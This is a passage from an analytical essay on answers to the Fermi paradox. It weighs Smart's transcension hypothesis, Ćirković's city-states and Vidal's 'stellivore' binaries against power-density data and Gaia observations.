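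Even if the aestivation hypothesis were right, it would not support Smart's view much. In it, civilisations gain by waiting and keeping large reserves, and they expand before they go quiet. The closest it comes to his view is a remark that the very largest black holes are colder than the space around them, and will be for hundreds of billions of years. They would therefore be good places to dump heat, which gives a civilisation a reason to live near a black hole but not to become one.

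### How many exceptions can there be?

Even if most civilisations are drawn to black holes, a single one that preferred to spread would bring back the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues argue that one solar system has enough resources to send self-copying machines to nearly every other solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. A billion-year head start would be ample time to take over our galaxy and those around it.

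Transcension can explain the Fermi paradox only if exceptions are very rare. If 10,000 civilisations have arisen in our galaxy, we should expect fewer than one exception only if each has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of resisting transcension and expanding. Even at exactly 1 in 10,000, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would have expanded. For us to be 95 per cent confident that none had, the chance for each civilisation would need to be about 1 in 200,000.

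The more civilisations there are, the more reliable transcension has to be to explain the Fermi paradox. Smart estimates that between two and two million civilisations will eventually merge in our group of galaxies, and his intuition favours the high end. If there were a million in our galaxy alone, each one's chance of being an exception would have to be below one in a million.

Smart replies that civilisations which stay in ordinary space are failures of development, and that such failures are "statistically very rare" late in any living thing's growth. For example, according to the Evo Devo Universe community's website, the failure rate of human pregnancies drops from 40 per cent in week 1 to 0.1 per cent in week 42. But at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, ten out of 10,000 civilisations would still stay in ordinary space.

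The comparison has another weakness. An embryo that fails to develop dies, but a civilisation that fails to transcend may multiply, which makes cancer a closer parallel. Cancer rates do give Smart's case some support. A human body has tens of trillions of cells and most people never develop the disease, so living things can achieve extremely low rates of failure per cell. They do this partly through immune cells that travel to a cancerous cell and kill it, but civilisations that had sealed themselves inside black holes could not intervene against others in this way. In NASA's volume, Smart describes the black hole as "a jail of its own choosing", from which not even information can escape.

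Smart could answer that transcension needs no enforcement because it is closer to a law of nature. He compares STEM compression to gravity, which makes escape harder the closer one gets, and proposes a "yet-unclear" relation between gravity and computation. With such a law, the hypothesis would not depend on luck, but nobody has formulated one.

To tell development from accident, we would need more than one case. We know which features of identical twins are developmental because both twins have them. Biologists can make similar comparisons on Earth, where animals on different continents have independently evolved similar forms, which gives some support to the idea that parts of evolution are predictable. We have no second technological civilisation to compare with ours, and ours has not transcended. Smart himself calls the evo-devo picture of the universe a "just so" story and a "suspicious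 fantasy" that we should treat warily until someone can evaluate it more objectively, and he describes the developmental singularity as even more speculative.

In the 2021 essay, Smart adds a moral reason to expect few exceptions. He argues that networks of intelligent beings become more ethical and empathetic as they grow more complex, and that machine intelligence will restrain itself better than biological life could. If so, advanced civilisations might all decline to overrun the galaxy. He cites histories in which human violence declines over the centuries, though readers disputed these in comments on the essay. He also admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". Ethical restraint could also explain the silence without transcension, because a civilisation could leave its neighbours alone out of kindness without ever going near a black hole.

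The unsigned main page of the community's website, which cites work from 2026, links the acceleration of complexity to reproduction. In animals, self-reinforcing processes drive one-way events such as ovulation and birth, and complexity might likewise accelerate because intelligence helps the universe reproduce. This proposal, which the page labels speculative, would give transcension a function, but it does not make the failure rate easier to estimate.

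### Silence without cosmic development

Smart's conclusion that civilisations stay small does not depend on his theory of the universe. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from efficiency, cost and motive. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps colonising, with a "city-state", which stays around its own star or a few nearby ones and perfects what it has.

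Ćirković argues that people expect empires because they project biological motives onto beings that will no longer have them. Animals spread into every available space because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so, but a society of digital minds has no genes to pass on. Expansion would also take a lot of resources, and a scattered civilisation would have slow communication, the problem Vidal raised against Stewart. Such a society would not have to move when its star ran out of fuel, either. Nuclear fusion releases less than 1 per cent of a star's mass as energy, and Ćirković says that at least ten times as much is available from the dead star's gravity.

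A city-state would be hard to see because it would waste no energy and so give off almost no light. Our city lights make the Earth's night side look inhabited from a distance, but street lamps that shine into the sky are wasting electricity. The city-state could still watch the galaxy through tiny probes, so it need not have lost interest in the outside world.

This explanation is better than Smart's in one respect, because it assumes much less. It requires no cosmic life cycle or new physics, and it would still hold if black holes turned out to be poor computers. But Ćirković is less persuasive about motives. Natural selection can act without genes on anything that copies itself, provided there are differences that affect how many copies are made, and digital minds would be very easy to copy. If a few of them liked to spread, their descendants would soon outnumber the descendants of those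 that stayed put.

His explanation also has to hold almost everywhere. Ćirković distrusts answers to the paradox that appeal to disasters or long periods of stagnation, because it is unclear whether they would apply across so many habitable places. He infers that very few paths lead to galactic empires, partly because we see no empires. That inference is reasonable if we already know that civilisations are common, but otherwise the absence of visible empires could mean that there are no other civilisations.

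Vinn goes further than either of them and envisions a future without technology. He regards civilisation as a set of aids for limited creatures. Writing makes up for poor memory, telescopes for weak eyes, and institutions for short lives. An immortal mind with unlimited memory and perfect senses would need none of these, and he presumes that every successful civilisation eventually creates something close to such a mind and then abandons its machines. Vinn notes the resemblance to Smart's hypothesis, though the minds he describes have no particular reason to end up in black holes.

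He also suggests that a sky without signs of technology is evidence of mature minds. But an empty galaxy would look just as quiet, so such a sky doesn't favour one explanation over the other. His account also leaves out the physical resources a mind needs, which Smart and Sandberg and colleagues at least try to account for. However advanced it is, a mind needs matter and energy to store its memories and correct errors in them. It would also need some way to collect that matter and energy, whether or not we would call that technology.

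## Does Vidal agree that advanced civilisations disappear into black holes?

Vidal agrees with Smart that intelligence tends to become smaller and denser, and that this trend leads to black holes. He credits Smart's work with making him take black-hole technology seriously. But he doesn't agree that the trend hides civilisations from us. In *Black Holes*, Vidal (2011) suggests that astronomers may already have seen some of these civilisations and mistaken them for ordinary pairs of stars.

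Vidal's objections to Stewart, about the resources needed for travel and the slowness of messages, also support Smart's side, because they are good reasons for a civilisation to stay at home. But Vidal disputes that such a civilisation would use too little energy for us to notice.

### Two ways to measure progress

Vidal places each civilisation on two scales. The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks them by energy use. A type I civilisation uses the energy of a planet like ours, type II that of a star, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and type III that of a galaxy. Kardashev extrapolated the growth in human energy use and calculated that humanity would reach type II in 5164 and type III in 7764. Those dates require energy use to grow by about 1 per cent every year.

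The Barrow scale, devised by the cosmologist John Barrow, ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. It runs from objects about a metre across, through genes, molecules, atoms, nuclei and elementary particles, to the structure of space-time at around 10<sup>−35</sup> metres. Barrow judged in 1998 that humanity had just reached atoms. Vidal links this progress towards smaller scales to Smart's STEM compression and thinks that people who search for other civilisations have neglected it.

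He also argues that there is more to explore at scales smaller than ours than at larger ones. A metre is 35 powers of ten larger than the Planck length, while the observable universe is only about 27 powers of ten larger than a metre. But physicists know of no structure in the smallest 17 or so of those 35 powers of ten, so nobody knows whether those scales contain anything to build with.

### What a black hole is good for

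Vidal assumes that a civilisation at the end of the Barrow scale would use black holes, the densest objects known. He suggests several purposes, including producing energy. Gas spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release up to about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as the fusion that powers stars.

Scientists would also want black holes because their interiors test the limits of current theories of physics and their gravity could act as a lens. The Sun's gravity brings light to a focus, starting at about 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A telescope there could perform a hundred to a billion times better than those on Earth, and a black hole would be a stronger lens. For computing, Vidal cites Lloyd's limit and adds that some theorists think a slowly rotating black hole would allow "hypercomputers", which could solve problems that no ordinary computer can.

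Vidal's philosophical reason is the wish to survive the heat death. Black holes have a role in cosmological artificial selection, and also in a 1979 proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson, in which a civilisation lasts forever by hibernating and using the slowing of time near a black hole. He notes that Dyson's original scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

Most of these purposes require the civilisation, or at least its machines, to be outside the black hole. A lens is useful only to someone at its focus, and the energy comes from gas that has not yet fallen in. Smart's hypothesis requires civilisations to end up where we cannot see them, and only two of Vidal's reasons, computing and perhaps universe-making, would lead them to go there.

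### Would an efficient civilisation be invisible?

Vidal himself raises the main difficulty, which he calls the efficiency objection. As civilisations become more efficient, small black holes would suit them better than large ones, and finding a small one would be like trying to detect nanotechnology on the Moon from the Earth. He describes this objection as the essence of Smart's answer to the Fermi paradox. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Smart had told him that a civilisation living off a black hole would leak nothing we could detect.

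Vidal replies that human technology has become steadily more efficient while using more energy. Efficiency limits what a civilisation can do where energy is scarce, but a civilisation with plentiful energy can advance on both scales. In their review *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) add that manipulating very small things can itself take a lot of energy, as it does in particle accelerators. They also cite the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that using energy more efficiently leads people to use more of it. They call Smart's view the "compression hypothesis", as opposed to the "expansion hypothesis", and conclude that a civilisation may not have to choose between the two scales. Vidal is the review's lead author, so it is not independent support for his position.

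The reply shows only that efficient civilisations could be visible, which is enough to refute the claim that they must be invisible. Jevons's effect depends on people wanting more of whatever has become cheaper. In some rich countries, total energy use has fallen since the early 2000s while efficiency has risen, though partly because they import more of their goods. Nobody knows whether a civilisation millions of years old would still want more. However, Vidal's search could succeed if only a few civilisations remain visible, whereas Smart's explanation of the Fermi paradox fails unless almost all of them vanish.

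Vidal gives a second reply in his book. In theory, a computer can run with almost no waste heat if it never erases anything. Vidal argues that a mind must eventually erase memories, so even a very efficient civilisation would produce some heat. That heat might be very slight, though. At the temperature of empty space, a civilisation could erase about 6 × 10<sup>39</sup> bits every second before its heat matched the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and heat at that temperature would hardly stand out from the background.

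### Civilisations that feed on stars

Vidal then suggests that a civilisation that used the energy of a star and had also mastered black holes might look like an accreting binary, in which a black hole draws gas from a companion star. In 2011 he counted 18 of these that astronomers had found. *The Beginning and the End* extends the idea to objects less dense than black holes, including neutron stars and white dwarfs. The dense object would be the civilisation, feeding on its companion star. The book calls these hypothetical civilisations "starivores", a name Vidal later changed to "stellivores".

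Vidal thinks a binary could be alive only if gas flows from one star to the other without the stars merging, some of the gas escapes from the system, and the flow switches on and off.

If Vidal is right, we have seen other civilisations without recognising them. This would explain why the sky seems empty without requiring every civilisation to hide, but it leaves open why none has taken over the Earth. Perhaps stellivores rarely need to move. AT Cnc, a white dwarf in an accreting binary, takes in about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilograms of gas a second. At that rate, a companion with half the Sun's mass would last about 160 million years, so a stellivore would need only about 60 such stars in 10 billion years. But if stellivores multiplied each time they moved, they could still have filled the galaxy.

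David Brin, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, raised another objection with Vidal, that a stellivore would be wasteful compared with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that catches all of a star's light. Vidal left open which would provide more power. The figures for AT Cnc favour accretion, since the falling gas alone should release about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> watts, ten times the Sun's output.

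Brin's objection about waste is harder to answer. Accreting binaries emit ultraviolet light and X-rays, which could still do useful work, whereas an efficient civilisation would use that energy and give off only cool waste heat. Vidal can reply that efficiency matters less when energy is plentiful. But then the trend towards efficiency, which helped lead him to dense objects, would be little guide to how those objects should look.

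### How much energy flows through them?

Vidal's 2011 paper left open whether anything controls the flow of energy in these binaries, how to distinguish an artificial system from a natural one, and how such binaries originate, evolve and migrate. In *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, Vidal and Kadian (2026) start on the question of control by measuring the flow. Their measure is power density, which the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed as a general measure of complexity. The Sun has a power density of about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a human body about 2.

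To calculate it for a binary, they multiply the mass that falls in each second by *c*<sup>2</sup> and by the fraction of that mass which becomes energy, then divide by the mass of the dense object. For AT Cnc this gives:

0.007 × (2 × 10<sup>14</sup> kg/s) × *c*<sup>2</sup> / (1.49 × 10<sup>30</sup> kg) ≈ 0.08 W/kg

Vidal and Kadian did this for 130 white dwarfs, 30 neutron stars and 19 black holes, and found averages of about 0.14, 0.32 and 0.41 watts per kilogram. Twenty of the white dwarfs accrete steadily, so they are poor candidates and serve as a control. The table lists them separately and adds medians calculated from the individual values.

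| Objects | Number | Mean (W/kg) | Median (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dwarfs, intermittent | 110 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| White dwarfs, steady (control) | 20 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Neutron stars | 30 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Black holes in binaries | 19 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Supermassive black holes (control) | 16 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The white-dwarf figures depend heavily on the assumed efficiency. The value of 0.007 is the fraction of mass that fusion turns into energy, and using it assumes that all the gas eventually burns. If we count only the energy released as gas falls onto the white dwarf, the fraction is about 0.00023 and the average for all 130 drops from 0.14 to 0.005. The median candidate's value would then be only a little over twice the Sun's. Much of the burning happens in nova explosions that can be thousands of years apart, so the lower figure better describes the energy flow at most times.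 The black-hole average, by contrast, may be too low, because rapid spin could raise it to 1.65.

The results are also more uneven than the averages suggest. Four of the 19 black holes account for more than 90 per cent of that group's total. Vidal and Kadian suggest that power density may rise from white dwarfs to neutron stars to black holes, and that the densest objects may be the most advanced, as the Barrow scale would imply. The medians do not show this, since the typical black hole scores well below the typical neutron star.

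The controls are a bigger problem. Young stars that are still gathering gas have clearly lower power densities than the candidates, as the hypothesis predicts. But the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies have a higher average than any group of candidates, and the steady white dwarfs average about seven times as much as the intermittent ones. High power density therefore doesn't distinguish the systems that Vidal thinks might be alive.

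A candle has a power density of about 100 watts per kilogram, 50 times that of a person. Vidal and Kadian answer that a candle cannot control its own flow of energy and burns until the wax has gone. They conclude that high power density is necessary for life but not sufficient. Even "necessary" is doubtful for a search from a distance. An astronomer who looked only for high power density would overlook the Earth, because life is such a small part of the planet's mass. Vidal and Kadian calculate that the Earth as a whole has a power density of about 0.00000003 watts per kilogram, some 7,000 times less than the Sun.

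### Control or ordinary physics?

Vidal and Kadian therefore look for signs that something regulates the flow. Accretion in their candidates starts and stops, and a magnetic white dwarf could in principle control it by tilting its magnetic field. Some neutron stars produce two bursts only minutes apart, too close together for enough fresh fuel to arrive, so some fuel must remain unburned after the first burst. The binary T CrB faded before its 1946 eruption, which resembles anticipation.

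A geyser also stores energy and releases it at intervals, without anyone controlling it. Water heats underground until steam throws it out, and then the vent refills. Vidal and Kadian reply that a geyser does not transform energy, erupts more predictably than a binary, and has only one feedback loop. But a geyser does transform energy, because it turns heat into motion. Unpredictability is not evidence of control either, since nobody controls the weather and it is much harder to predict than the temperature of a room with a thermostat. Several interacting feedback loops would be better evidence, but the paper does not show that any particular binary has loops that ordinary physics cannot explain.

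Astronomers already have an explanation that resembles the geyser. Gas from the companion collects in a disc around the dense object until the disc is hot enough for the gas to flow inwards quickly. The disc then drains, cools and fills again. If gas arrives fast enough, the disc stays hot and accretion never stops. This theory predicts that steady systems have higher inflows than intermittent ones, which fits the white dwarfs in the table. The stellivore hypothesis gives no reason to expect that pattern.

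The standard theory has gaps, including long-standing uncertainty about what makes the gas in the disc viscous. Vidal and Kadian accept that even 200 unsolved problems would not prove that anything is alive. They say biological models would have to predict the behaviour of binaries better than astrophysical ones do, and offer their paper as a reason to start building such models.

Vidal says that a binary system could be both natural and artificial. A river forms naturally, but people can dam it, and a civilisation might likewise take over a binary that it didn't make. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because showing that a binary formed naturally would no longer count against it.

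*The Beginning and the End* offers a more definite test, which is to look for black holes lighter than about three Suns. Collapsing stars should not leave black holes that light, so Vidal thinks that finding one would point to an artificial origin. However, two neutron stars can also merge to form one, and astronomers think this probably happened in a merger they detected in 2017.

### Do they move towards food?

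Vidal's most distinctive prediction is that a stellivore that had nearly exhausted its companion should head for the nearest star, whereas nothing would steer a natural object in that direction. In 2023 he and three colleagues tested this prediction on spider pulsars, fast-spinning neutron stars that are wearing away small companions. They used data from Gaia, a European space telescope that measured the positions and motions of stars. Vidal and Kadian say only that the predictions are "consistent with" observations of spider pulsars, and give no figures.

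That phrase can describe anything from a striking result to a coincidence. An object moving in a random direction has less than a 1 per cent chance of heading within 10 degrees of a particular star. If 100 stars are scattered around it, the chance of heading that close to at least one of them is better than even. How strong the evidence is depends on whether the researchers fixed the target and the margin of error in advance, and on how often random motion would produce an equally close match.

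More recently, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for stellar engines, hypothetical machines that push a star through space. In *Gaia DR3 Limits on Stellar Engine Technosignatures in Nearby Stars*, they examined 406,984 stars within about 650 light-years. After modelling the effects of unseen companions and measurement errors, they set a 95 per cent upper limit of about 12 per million on the share of stars that could have a sustained sideways acceleration above 2.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> metres per second squared.

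The sample covers nearby stars in general rather than accreting binaries, so it does not test the stellivore hypothesis directly. The threshold is also extremely high, since a star accelerating at that rate would gain about 8 kilometres per second every year. Accelerating the Sun that much with light alone would take some 400 million times its present output. The limits are much weaker for engines that produce less acceleration, including any that a stellivore might use to drift towards its next star over thousands of years.
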